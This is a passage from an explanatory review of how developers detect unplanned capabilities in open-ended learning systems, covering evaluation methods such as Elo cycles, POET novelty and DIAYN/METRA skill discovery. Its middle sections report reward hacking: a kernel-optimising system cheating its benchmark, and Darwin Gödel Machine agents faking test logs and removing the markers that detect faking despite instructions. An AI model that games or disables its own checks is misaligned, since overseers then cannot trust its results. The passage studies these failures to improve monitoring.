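In another variant, hiders had to protect food from seekers. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, while the seekers couldn't move, and walled them in with long boxes. Baker and colleagues call this behaviour "completely surprising to us". It closely resembles the earlier invented example of an agent that traps its rival in a corner.

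Some of these behaviours are better described as exploits. Baker and colleagues themselves list surfing among the ways in which agents took advantage of small inaccuracies in the environment, and OpenAI's own account says that the team had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. Packt Hub, a technology site, lists others, including hiders that used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area and seekers that launched themselves upwards by running at a ramp at the right angle. A physical robot could not surf like this. Still, the seekers did learn to fetch a box, climb onto it and steer it to a target, and a developer who wanted to know what they could do in that world would have needed to know about it. (Tests of whether the agents' skills carried over to new tasks gave mixed results.)

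Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was not involved in the work, asked in the Quanta article whether such results should surprise anyone after similar successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. Surprise depends on the observer, so it is a poor test of whether a capability was unplanned.

### Language models that rewrite programs

Since 2025 similar reports have come from systems in which a language model edits programs and an evolutionary procedure keeps the better versions. The company Sakana AI built one to speed up CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) relayed the company's claim of speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* recounts that users of the social network X soon found that the code performed worse than average, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher,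 pointed out that the developers had run their benchmark twice and got wildly different results. Sakana AI, which had published the odd scores as real speed-ups, then acknowledged that its system had found a way to "cheat" by exploiting flaws in how the company measured success.

Sakana AI developed a second, better-documented system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and stores it in an archive from which later versions can branch off. The underlying language model stays the same. After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

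When its input grew very long, the language model sometimes wrote out a test command and its results as plain text, without running anything. One invented log lists six tests, all passed, in 0.001 seconds. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such logs then became part of the model's input, so it continued as if its changes had passed the tests. This is a fault in the language model more than a capability the procedure had produced. The more relevant finding came when the researchers gave the system a new score that rewarded versions for not faking their use of tools. Many versions reduced the problem, but some instead removed the markers that the scoring function used to detect faking, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. One of these versions achieved a perfect score. The researchers found out because the system records every change to the code.

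Sakana AI says that this happened "in some cases" and gives no rate. It also required the agent to have permission to edit code that its own detector depended on, and a developer can avoid that setup.

### How people noticed

The table lists the first sign of trouble in each of ten cases and what explained it. Four of these cases, also from Lehman and colleagues, have not been mentioned so far.

| Case | First sign | What explained it |
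|---|---|---|
| Creatures meant to jump that somersaulted instead | Jump scores improved nearly tenfold | Watching the creatures |
| Organisms that stopped replicating during tests | Replication rates rose when they should have stayed flat | Checking the test inputs |
| Distant opening move in five-in-a-row | Many wins | Opponents' programs had crashed |
| Deleted target files | Sudden perfect scores | Inspecting the programs by hand |
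| Aircraft brake that overloaded the simulator | Near-perfect solutions almost at once | Checking the force calculation |
| Robot arm that swung itself round with its main motor dead | Training took five times as long as before | Watching the arm |
| Organisms with doubled genomes | Reviewers of a paper saw two clusters in the data | Comparing genome lengths |
| Box surfing | Apparently, the sight of agents doing it | The rule for applying force |
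| Kernels that did not run faster | Outside users got slower code | Examining the benchmark code |
| Removed detection markers | A perfect score, on a measure the agent had disabled | The record of code changes |

Most of these discoveries began when a measurement contradicted someone's expectation. Ofria knew that replication rates should stay flat, and the engineer who evolved the aircraft brake knew that the problem was hard. Developers of open-ended systems often lack such firm expectations, though the hide-and-seek team did expect that nothing more would happen.

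No purpose-built detector caught any of these behaviours. Two of the research teams had a detector for exactly the property they cared about (Ofria's isolated test and the Sakana team's markers), but neither detector showed a problem. In each case the detector's result also determined which versions did well in the selection, so the procedure favoured any version that passed, whether or not it had the property. A measurement that played no part in the selection exposed the problem. Developers would benefit from keeping at least one such measurement.

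A researcher may see a surprising result without recognising its importance. A master's student named Frénoy was examining simulated genomes that had kept costly genes for cooperation when most populations had lost them. He saw that these genes overlapped with essential ones, so mutations could hardly remove one without damaging the other. He thought this was an uninteresting quirk of the software until colleagues at a laboratory meeting told him that overlapping genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on them.

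### The missing denominator

One well-checked case is enough to prove that something can happen. Ofria's experiment, for example, showed that an organism can replicate slowly in a test and quickly elsewhere. Cases also suggest precautions, such as varying test inputs or storing target files where the system under test can't reach them.

They do not show how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but 90 submissions can't establish it. If N is the number of experiments that the researchers on the mailing lists had run, s the share that produced a surprise, d the chance that somebody noticed it, and r the chance that this person remembered it and sent it in, then

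```
submissions  ≈  N × s × d × r
```

Only the number of submissions, 90, is known. Suppose researchers ran 10,000 experiments. If they noticed and submitted every surprise, 0.9 per cent of the experiments would have produced one. If they noticed one in ten surprises and submitted one in ten of those, the figure would be 90 per cent.

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. That would help with r and perhaps with N, but not with d, because nobody can report a surprise they missed. Ecologists' estimators for unseen species don't solve the problem either, since they need a log of all observations, including the dull ones, and the collection contains only stories that someone found striking.

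Researchers can report how often a capability appears when they decide in advance what to look for. Richard Lenski and colleagues wanted to know whether digital organisms would evolve a logic function that checks whether two numbers are equal. Because they could test every population for this function, they could report that it evolved in about half of them. Researchers can't run such a test for a skill that nobody has imagined.

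The missing cases probably also differ from the reported ones. Most cases in the table were noticed because they raised a score, slowed training or crashed something. A skill that leaves the score unchanged would be much less likely to appear in such a collection. Some surprises stay hidden for a very long time even when many people could find them. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolved agent found a sequence of actions after which the game stopped advancing and awarded points continuously, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug after decades of play.

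Reading the records more thoroughly would raise the chance of noticing an unplanned capability. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of populations of language-model agents, notes that researchers often look for surprising outcomes by hand, which takes too long for large experiments. Its researchers therefore have another language model read the logs after a run and flag events that may be new or interesting, though they acknowledge that these judgements are still subjective.

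Adding a second reader, human or machine, also gives a rough estimate of how many behaviours both missed. Suppose a person finds 12 unplanned behaviours in a set of logs, a model finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The model found half of the person's 12. If it finds half of all the behaviours, there are about 20, and since the two lists together contain 16, about 4 remain unseen. This assumes that the two readers miss behaviours independently. If both tend to miss subtle behaviours, as seems likely, the true number is higher. The estimate also excludes behaviours that leave no trace in the logs.

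## Comparing checkpoints and populations of agents

Developers of open-ended systems rarely know what score to expect, unlike the people who made most of the accidental discoveries. An XLand agent that earns reward in 400 of an episode's 900 steps may have played well or badly, depending on the goal, the world and the opponents, and for most tasks nobody knows the best possible score. But developers can give the same task to other agents and compare the results. A change in an agent's standing among them suggests that it has learned something.

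### Normalised percentiles

Stooke and colleagues needed such a scale to decide which agents to copy during training. A plain average would give too much weight to goals that allow high scores. An agent's worst result would stay at zero if any task in the set was impossible.

They therefore start with the agent's worst-case return on each goal, which is its average reward over many worlds against the known co-players that give it the most trouble. They divide this by the best worst-case return that any known agent, or random mixture of known agents, achieves on the same goal. If Πₜ is the population of agents known at time t, then

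```
perf(π | g)   =  min over co-players from Πₜ of the average return of π on g
norm(g)       =  max over agents π' from Πₜ of perf(π' | g)
score(π | g)  =  perf(π | g) / norm(g)
```

The researchers then sort an agent's scores on all goals and describe the agent by the 0th to 50th percentiles, 51 numbers in total. The 0th is the score on its worst goal and the 50th is its median score. One agent is better than another only if it is at least as good at all 51 percentiles and strictly better at one or more. The researchers leave out the upper half because they wanted broad ability, so an agent that excels at fewer than half the goals and scores zero on the rest should not beat one that does modestly well on all of them.

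Here is an invented example with two agents, P and Q, and four goals.

| Goal | Best known return | P's return | P's score | Q's return | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 540 | 0.9 | 120 | 0.2 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 0.8 | 150 | 0.5 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.8 |
| D | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | 45 | 0.9 |

P's average return is 210 and Q's is 99. But sorted from lowest to highest, both agents' scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so they tie even though they are good at opposite things.

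If P trains further and its return on D rises from 10 to 20, its score on D doubles to 0.4. That is still its lowest score, so the ordered list becomes 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, and the new checkpoint is better than the old one.

If P's return on C also falls from 50 to 30, the list becomes 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9. The lowest score has risen but the second lowest has fallen, so neither checkpoint is better. If P instead improves only on goal A, to a perfect score, the lower half of the list stays the same and the measure shows no difference.

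The training software used an even coarser comparison. In generations three to five, it compared only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and required their sum to be more than 1 per cent higher. A skill that helps on one goal in a thousand would hardly change any of these percentiles.

The scale also shifts. Whenever a better agent joins the population, norm(g) rises and an unchanged agent's score falls. For their published results, Stooke and colleagues kept the reference agents fixed, which allows scores above 100 per cent. Their final agent had a median score of 112 per cent and a 10th percentile of 82 per cent. It therefore did better than the reference agents on a typical goal, but a perfect player might do far better.

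The final agent scored above zero on 95 per cent of the test tasks. No agent scored on the remaining tasks, and the researchers found that people could not solve them either. Nearly all of these unsolved tasks required the agent to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one, a physics bug had put the object out of reach.

### A tournament of thirteen checkpoints

Stooke and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of the fifth-generation agent every 10 billion steps. They played the 13 checkpoints against one another and against themselves in three hand-written games, for a total of 13 × 13 = 169 pairings. In hide and seek and in a game called Chicken, each pair played once in each of 1,000 worlds. In the third game, which tested conflict avoidance, each pair played 1,000 episodes in a single world.

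In hide and seek, later checkpoints were better in both roles, but hiding and seeking did not improve together. The researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium, a choice of checkpoint for each side (or a random mixture of checkpoints) from which neither side could gain by changing its choice alone. At first the seeker's choice stayed at checkpoint 1 while the hider's kept moving to the newest checkpoint, which suggests that only hiding was improving. Later the hider's choice stopped moving and the seeker's advanced, and this switch happened several times. Baker and colleagues had seen a similar alternation, partly through statistics on how agents moved objects, but their hiders and seekers trained against each other, whereas the XLand checkpoints did not.

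In the conflict game, one agent earns reward if either a purple or a yellow sphere is on the orange floor. Its opponent wants the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres are equally far away, so the first agent's only obvious reason to choose the purple one is to avoid a struggle. Later checkpoints chose it more often. When a checkpoint played a copy of itself, this tendency rose with training while the score stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at reward would have missed the change. (With only one world, a growing preference for purple, or for that side of the room, could look the same. Games against a motionless opponent would help to tell these explanations apart.)

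Chicken is a standard game in which each player can cooperate or try to dominate:

| | Other cooperates | Other dominates |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **You dominate** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

An XLand agent can't earn more than 1 per step, so the researchers represented the payoff of 2 by giving players two ways to earn reward by dominating. Checkpoints tended to dominate very early versions of the agent, but later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires two capable players.

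The researchers kept these games out of training, so the agent's better play must have come from training on other tasks rather than from practising the games themselves. To explain the improvement at hide and seek, they point to training games in which the agent had to see another player who was pursuing an unrelated goal. The agent may have carried over something quite general, such as better navigation, rather than a skill specific to hiding.

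With 1,000 episodes per pairing, large differences between checkpoints are unlikely to be due to chance. However, all 13 checkpoints came from one generation's training, and another run might have developed differently.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

Developers often reduce a tournament to one rating per player. In the system that Arpad Elo devised, the predicted chance that player i beats player j is

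```
1 / (1 + 10^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400))
```

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. After each game, a player's rating changes by 16 or 32 points times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the prediction. If successive checkpoints have the same rating, it is tempting to conclude that nothing new has appeared.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock-paper-scissors to show how ratings can mislead. Suppose checkpoint 1 always plays rock, checkpoint 2 paper and checkpoint 3 scissors. Each beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three end up with the same rating. The ratings predict an even chance in every game, although paper always beats rock. Checkpoint 3 has a strategy that neither earlier checkpoint had, but its rating is the same as theirs.

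Elo ratings stop changing when each player's predicted wins equal its actual wins. They therefore depend on the row totals in the table of results, and many different tables have the same totals. To recover what the totals leave out, Balduzzi and colleagues convert each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A player's rating is then the average of its row. Subtracting the differences between ratings from the table leaves a cyclic part, which is zero only if the ratings explain every result.

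Suppose each strategy beats the one it counters 80 per cent of the time instead of always. The log-odds are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for a favourable pairing and −1.39 for an unfavourable one. Every row averages zero, so the ratings are equal and the whole table is cyclic. A developer who repeats this calculation while adding checkpoints can notice a new strategy even when the ratings stay flat.

Cycles also occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues examined results for seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a rival program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a cycle:

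| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Adding two numbers per player to describe its place in the cycle corrected both predictions.

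An Elo rating also depends on which other agents are in the pool. Adding many copies of an agent that a player beats raises that player's rating, which is a problem when the pool consists of very similar checkpoints. Balduzzi and colleagues instead propose Nash averaging, which is unaffected by redundant copies.

The same approach works for a table of agents and tasks. The developer compares each score with what the agent's average skill and the task's average difficulty would predict. If a checkpoint's average is flat but it suddenly does much better than predicted on one task, the developer at least knows which task to investigate. But even a complete table can reveal a new strategy only if the strategy changes a result against an opponent or on a task in the table.

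### How Enhanced POET uses agents to measure tasks

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, generates obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. Each course has its own agent, and the algorithm regularly tests whether an agent from one course does better on another. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) added a way to judge whether a course is really new.

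The measure compares courses by how the agents rank on them. The software runs every current and archived agent on each course, clips extremely low and high scores, and replaces the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks, and a course's novelty is its average distance to the five nearest courses.

Suppose there are three agents: a runner, a shuffler and one that walks with a leg raised. On flat ground they rank in that order, which gives the list (0.5, 0, −0.5). A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged is at distance zero from flat ground, however different it looks. On a course with high stumps, the raised leg becomes an advantage, and the list might be (0, −0.5, 0.5). The distance between the two lists is √(0.25 + 0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.22, so this course counts as new.

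Such a reordering is a sign that the agents differ in some skill that earlier courses did not reveal. The measure needs no list of skills or obstacle types, but it can't detect a skill that all the agents share equally. It also takes more computation. In the original POET domain, Wang and colleagues needed about 82 per cent more to get the same variety as with a measure designed by hand for that domain.

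Their second measure, ANNECS, is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An environment counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all agents from the run so far, and if some agent later solved it, which excludes impossible environments.

In the original POET, the count of new courses created and solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because the fixed list of obstacle types limited variety. Enhanced POET generates its landscapes with small neural networks that can grow more complex, and its count kept rising through 60,000 iterations, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that took longer to solve.

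A count can level off before the tasks run out. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) found that Enhanced POET's count grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations in their smaller set-up, while the count for a version whose agents could expand their own networks kept growing steadily. They conclude that the fixed networks were running short of capacity. They ran each algorithm only twice, so exactly when the slowdown began is uncertain.

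A rising count of solved courses is good evidence that agents keep solving things they could not solve before. But each course adds one to the total, whether it required a new way of walking or a slightly longer stride. Wang and colleagues also found that agents tended to specialise in particular courses, so testing only the best agent would miss much of what the population can do.

### Forking a run

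Comparisons within one run can't show whether a capability was bound to appear or depended on luck. To find out, Ecoffet and colleagues propose that developers train for a fixed period, copy the whole state of the run, and continue each copy with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices). The developers would then measure how far the copies diverge.

If a developer forks a run into eight copies and a climbing skill appears in all of them, the state at the fork and the training set-up probably made the skill likely. If it appears in only one, chance after the fork mattered a great deal. Forking at several points could also narrow down when the skill became likely. If one copy in eight develops it after an early fork and all eight do after a later one, something that happened between the two forks probably made it more likely.

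Eight copies might still not reveal a rare skill. A skill that arises in 30 per cent of continuations has about a 6 per cent chance of being absent from all eight. Running them would also take a lot of computing. One Enhanced POET run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or about 216,000 core-hours. Forking it halfway into eight copies would take four and a half times as much, nearly a million core-hours.

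In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues cited two studies of chance in evolutionary algorithms, Taylor and Hallam (1998) and Wagenaar and Adami (2004), but wrote that such work had not yet covered recent open-ended algorithms. Independent repeat runs can partly substitute for such studies. Wang and colleagues ran Enhanced POET five times, and the median count kept rising. But even similar counts could come from quite different sets of skills, and runs that differ from the start can't show when their paths became fixed.

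### From a date to a description

All these comparisons are better at showing when something changed than what changed. If results in the tournament table jump between two checkpoints, someone still has to watch games to find out what changed, but only a short list of them rather than the recordings of a whole training run.

Stooke and colleagues compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations. As a seeker, the older agent stood still once it saw its opponent, while the newer one followed the opponent closely and rarely lost sight of it. In another game, the agent earned reward while a sphere was neither in its grip nor touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The older agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, scoring during the brief falls. The newer one threw the sphere up the slope and often trapped it against a wall with its body, which let the agent keep scoring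 without moving for the rest of the episode.

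## Unsupervised skill discovery as an inventory of behaviour

Comparing agents requires tasks or opponents, but unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning, starts without any tasks. It trains one policy to behave in many distinguishable ways, without rewarding it for achieving anything. This produces a numbered set of behaviours that a developer can watch one after another. The set resembles the inventory that the developer of an open-ended agent would want, but it describes a newly trained policy instead of that agent, and it can have large gaps.

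### A reward for being recognisable

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method, DIAYN. It gives the policy an extra input, a code z, which the software draws at random at the start of each episode, say a number from 1 to 8, and keeps until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, takes the state of the environment at each step and predicts the code. The policy earns reward when the discriminator gives the true code a high probability, and the discriminator trains on the same episodes to improve its predictions. In this literature, a "skill" is what the policy does under one code.

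The reward at each step is

```
r  =  log q(z|s) − log p(z)
```

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true code in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code in the first place. With 8 equally likely codes, p(z) is 1/8. If the discriminator gives the true code a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln 0.9 + ln 8 = −0.11 + 2.08 ≈ 1.97 nats (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the discriminator can do no better than chance, the reward is ln(1/8) + ln 8 = 0. If it is confidently wrong and leaves only 0.01 for the true code, the policy loses about 2.5.

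This reward encourages high mutual information between codes and states, which measures how much the state reveals about the code. DIAYN adds a term for randomness, so the full objective is

```
maximise   H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)
```

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the codes vary, the second requires that the state give the code away, and the third rewards each skill for choosing its actions as randomly as possible. Randomness is there to push the skills apart. If two skills stay close together, random actions will carry one into the other's territory, and the discriminator will confuse them.

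The discriminator uses states rather than actions because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. For example, someone watching a robot arm grip a cup can't tell how hard it squeezes if the cup doesn't move.

DIAYN also keeps all codes equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, makes the more distinctive skills more likely, so the others get too little practice to improve. When Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with 50 codes, the effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten. An inventory made that way would list only the most distinctive behaviours.

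### What DIAYN found

"Diversity Is All You Need" tested DIAYN on several simulated robots. The half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. Some of the hopper's skills scored at least 1,000 points on the standard hopping benchmark, although training never used that score. Algorithms trained directly on the benchmark reach 1,000 to 3,000.

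The four-legged ant robot learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but it did not learn a skill for walking in a straight line. Someone who read the list of skills without knowing what such a robot can do would have had no reason to suspect that one was missing.

The method often found several solutions to the same problem. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, some skills reversed first to gather momentum, while others drove forwards, back, and forwards again. A benchmark score would not show this variety, which could matter to a developer if one of the solutions stops working.

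### Why METRA rewards distance

Being distinguishable is a weak requirement. *Diversity is All You Need* acknowledges that a slight difference in states is enough to meet it, and *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) notes that skills trained to be distinguishable may not move the agent far from where it started. Suppose eight skills consist of standing still with the head at eight different angles. If the discriminator can read the angles, each skill earns the full 2.08 nats per step, the same as if the skills ran in eight different directions, and standing still is easier to learn.

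Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, therefore replaced mutual information with a measure that takes distance into account. Their method learns a map φ that places every state at a point in a small space, often of only two dimensions. For the robots that have such a continuous space, the code z is a direction in it. The reward is

```
r  =  (φ(s') − φ(s)) · z
with  ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1   for any two states one step apart
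```

where s′ is the state that follows s. Over an episode the map positions in between cancel out, and the total reward is the distance from the first state to the last, measured along z. In an episode of 200 steps, a policy that moves along z at full speed earns 200, one that moves at 60 degrees to z earns 100, and one that sways on the spot earns roughly nothing.

The constraint keeps two states no further apart on the map than the smallest number of steps between them, so the map spreads out along whatever takes longest to change. For the ant, that is its position on the floor rather than the pose of its legs. Measuring distance in steps also works when the agent sees only images, where a difference in pixels means little.

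Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. Only METRA found varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that both used camera images as input. The floor was coloured so that the images showed where the robots were. Methods that try to visit every possible state did badly even with the ant robot, because it can keep reaching new combinations of joint angles while staying in the same place.

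It is less clear why METRA works. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's way of learning the map is nearly equivalent to maximising mutual information, and that its policy maximises mutual information plus a term that encourages exploration. They built a simpler method based on this interpretation, and it performed about as well as METRA across six tasks. When they trained it on mutual information alone, it found no skills. The two groups therefore disagree about the theory but agree that recognisability alone is not enough. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still starts from METRA's distance-maximising objective.

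METRA's measure can understate changes that are hard to reverse, which matters for safety. Distance on the map is the same in both directions, so it can't exceed the shorter of the two journeys. If an agent can drop off a ledge in one step but needs 200 to climb back, the two states are at most one unit apart. Breaking something permanently could also count as a very small change. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their map may be too restrictive where the two journeys are very unequal, though this caused little trouble in their tests. They also assume that the agent can observe the full state and that the rules of the world never change. XLand meets neither condition, because the agent has only a first-person view and shares the world with other players.

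### A list about the environment

DIAYN and METRA both train a new policy, so their lists show what that policy can learn in an environment, not what an already trained agent can do. If a developer ran METRA in XLand and one of the skills propped a slab against a raised floor, this would prove that ramps are possible there, but not that the existing XLand agent can build one. The list might also omit things the existing agent does well, because a new policy with a few dozen skill codes is unlikely to rediscover everything that agent learned from 700,000 games.

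A developer can still use a list of this kind to decide what to test for. A skill-discovery run in the hide-and-seek team's simulator might have found box surfing sooner, since riding a box takes an agent to places it could not otherwise reach. The team would then have known to look for box surfing, but not whether their own seekers could do it yet.

### Turning the method on a trained agent

To inventory an existing agent's behaviour, a developer could freeze its network and search over its inputs. The XLand agent suits this method well because it receives its goal as a formula. The developer would train a small new network to turn each code into a goal, and a discriminator to guess the code from the states that followed when the frozen agent acted on that goal. The inventory would consist of the goals whose results the discriminator could recognise.

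The search could also set the agent's hidden state, the memory that many agents carry from one step to the next. This might bring out behaviour that no formula in the goal language would specify. But values that never arise in normal operation could just make the agent flail, and the flailing might be quite recognisable.

Either version would need two precautions. First, the discriminator should not receive colour information. Otherwise it could easily distinguish holding a purple sphere from holding a yellow one, and the inventory would fill up with copies of one skill. Second, the search must not supply the skill itself, which it might do by steering the agent if it could change the input at every step. Running the same search on an untrained network of the same design would help here, because any skill that appears in both cases is little evidence of what the agent learned.

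Park and colleagues carried out part of this procedure when they tested whether METRA's skills were useful. They froze the policy and trained a controller to choose codes for it, which is a search over the inputs of a frozen network. But the controller was trained to maximize reward on a given task rather than to find varied behaviour, and the policy had been built to accept codes.

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach and colleagues started with a recording of the states an expert had visited and calculated which DIAYN skill was most likely to have produced it. They multiplied q(z|s) over all the recorded states and chose the skill z with the largest product. With the half-cheetah, the chosen skill imitated three of four recordings (standing upright, flipping and falling on its face) but not a handstand. In 600 further tests, recordings with a higher discriminator score had closer matches,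 and 50 skills gave closer matches than 5.

A developer could compare recordings of an existing agent with such a catalogue and examine those that match badly, since they may show behaviour the catalogue lacks. However, the discriminator's probabilities over all codes add up to 1, so they only measure how well each skill fits relative to the others. The discriminator may therefore give the least unsuitable skill a high probability even when the recording is very strange. The recordings in the 600 tests came from another DIAYN run, so they were probably not very strange. It would be safer to measure the distance between the recording and the imitation directly.

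*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024) comes closest to an inventory of a finished agent. It groups the runs of a trained policy into modes of behaviour and examines where the policy switches between them. The policy drives a car that sometimes lacks the energy to reach its goal directly. Near the point where the car has just enough energy, the policy switched modes inconsistently. The researchers suspected that it had not learned to handle this region correctly, and altering the policy there supported their suspicion. The method works on an agent as it is, but it can sort only behaviour that the agent has already shown, so it would miss a latent skill.

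### What mutual information leaves out

Even for a new policy, a list built on mutual information is incomplete. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove this for worlds with a finite number of states in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, giving later steps less weight. Plotted with these shares as coordinates, the achievable policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some such reward. A complete inventory would therefore need a policy for each corner.

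An invented game with three buttons shows how a corner can go missing. Wherever the agent is, pressing a button sends it to one of three places with these chances:

| Button | Left side | Right side | Ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 20% |

An agent that always presses C spends twice as much time on the ledge as one that always presses A or B, so C is the best policy for keeping the agent there. But mutual information is the average divergence between each skill's shares of time and the shares for all skills combined, so maximising it favours skills that are far from the average. If half the codes press A and half press B, the average shares are 45, 45 and 10 per cent. A and B each diverge from this average by 0.31 nats, and C by only 0.04. Assigning any of the codes to C would lower the mutual information, so the optimal list contains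 A and B but omits C.

The general proof works by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. At the optimum, all the skills on the list have the same divergence from the average. In a world with |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free numbers and the shared divergence is one more, which makes |S| unknowns. Each distinct skill imposes one equation on them, so barring coincidences there can be at most |S| distinct skills. With |A| actions, the polytope can have up to |A| to the power |S| corners. Ten states and four actions allow at most 10 skills but as many as 1,048,576 corners. Extra codes only duplicate skills already on the list.

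Each skill in the inventory is optimal for some reward, so none of them is just noise. A realistic environment has far more states than anyone has codes, so the inventory will rarely reach the limit of |S| skills, but the button example shows that the objective can leave out a useful skill long before the limit is reached.

Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no tractable algorithm that finds every corner, and *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) still described the problem as open. Its method could in principle apply, but would have to describe each state with as many numbers as there are states. The 2021 proof treats each skill as having its own network, whereas real methods share one network among all skills and may reach fewer corners. The proof also concerns pure mutual information, so it does not carry over directly to METRA.

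More encouragingly, the same analysis shows that the average of the skills' state shares is the best starting point for adapting to an unknown reward in the worst case, assuming an idealised form of learning. Eysenbach and colleagues admit that this form of learning is somewhat unrealistic, but the result still suggests that discovered skills may be more useful as a starting point for further training than as a checklist.

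### Choosing what counts as different

All these methods depend on someone's decision about which differences matter. Baker and colleagues showed how much depends on that decision by putting agents in the hide-and-seek world without the game and rewarding them only for novelty. They used count-based exploration, which gives an agent a reward of 0.1/√N for its Nth visit to a state, so the reward is 0.1 on the first visit and 0.01 on the hundredth.

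When the tally recorded only the boxes' positions, the agent learned to navigate and kept moving boxes. When it also recorded their rotation and velocity, or everything the agents could observe, agents moved less and moved boxes far less. This is probably because there were many more possible states. The software divided each measurement into 30 bins, so the two coordinates of one box give 900 combinations. Three more measurements for rotation and velocity would raise this to 24.3 million, and an agent could then earn novelty rewards by nudging and turning a box without moving it far. Random network distillation, a more elaborate novelty reward designed for large observations, did only slightly better.

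Baker and colleagues conclude that in complex environments a person has to choose the interesting measurements by hand. This complicates the search for unplanned capabilities. For example, a reward based on counts of box positions would have encouraged agents to push boxes in many ways but not to lock them in place, which proved essential to the hiders.

DIAYN allows the same choice, because a developer can restrict the discriminator's input. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, the resulting skills were better for walking to a series of waypoints. The restriction presumably also hid most of the ant's leg movements from the discriminator.

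Language models can take over some of this work. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) uses ChatGPT or Claude to write a short function that scores each state 1 if it is desirable and 0 if not, then multiplies METRA's reward by that score. For the half-cheetah, the function checked whether the body had tipped by more than 90 degrees. For robots that see through a camera, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, judged whether each image was closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over". In the camera version, plain METRA flipped the cheetah in over 70 per cent of episodes. The guided version flipped it least among the methods that learned to move around, and covered about as much ground as METRA.

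Yang and colleagues wanted a robot that doesn't damage itself, so they removed the flips. Someone assessing an agent would want the flips in the inventory, and could reverse the two descriptions to search for them. The approach also works for some behaviours that are hard to define in numbers, such as a humanoid looking "twisted" or "stretched". But a person still has to think of the behaviour before describing it.

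An automated judge may also rely on the wrong features. A competing method in the same experiments used a classifier trained on demonstrations of good and bad behaviour. The classifier had learned to rely on the colour of the ground. It gave high scores to bad behaviour it had not seen before and failed to prevent the cheetah from flipping in more than 35 per cent of episodes.

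## Quality-diversity archives as maps of behaviour

Quality-diversity algorithms search for a large collection of solutions that differ from one another and are each good examples of their kind. As in skill discovery, a person usually decides which differences count, but here they do so by defining a grid, and anyone can see which parts of it are still empty. The best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites), which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

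### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

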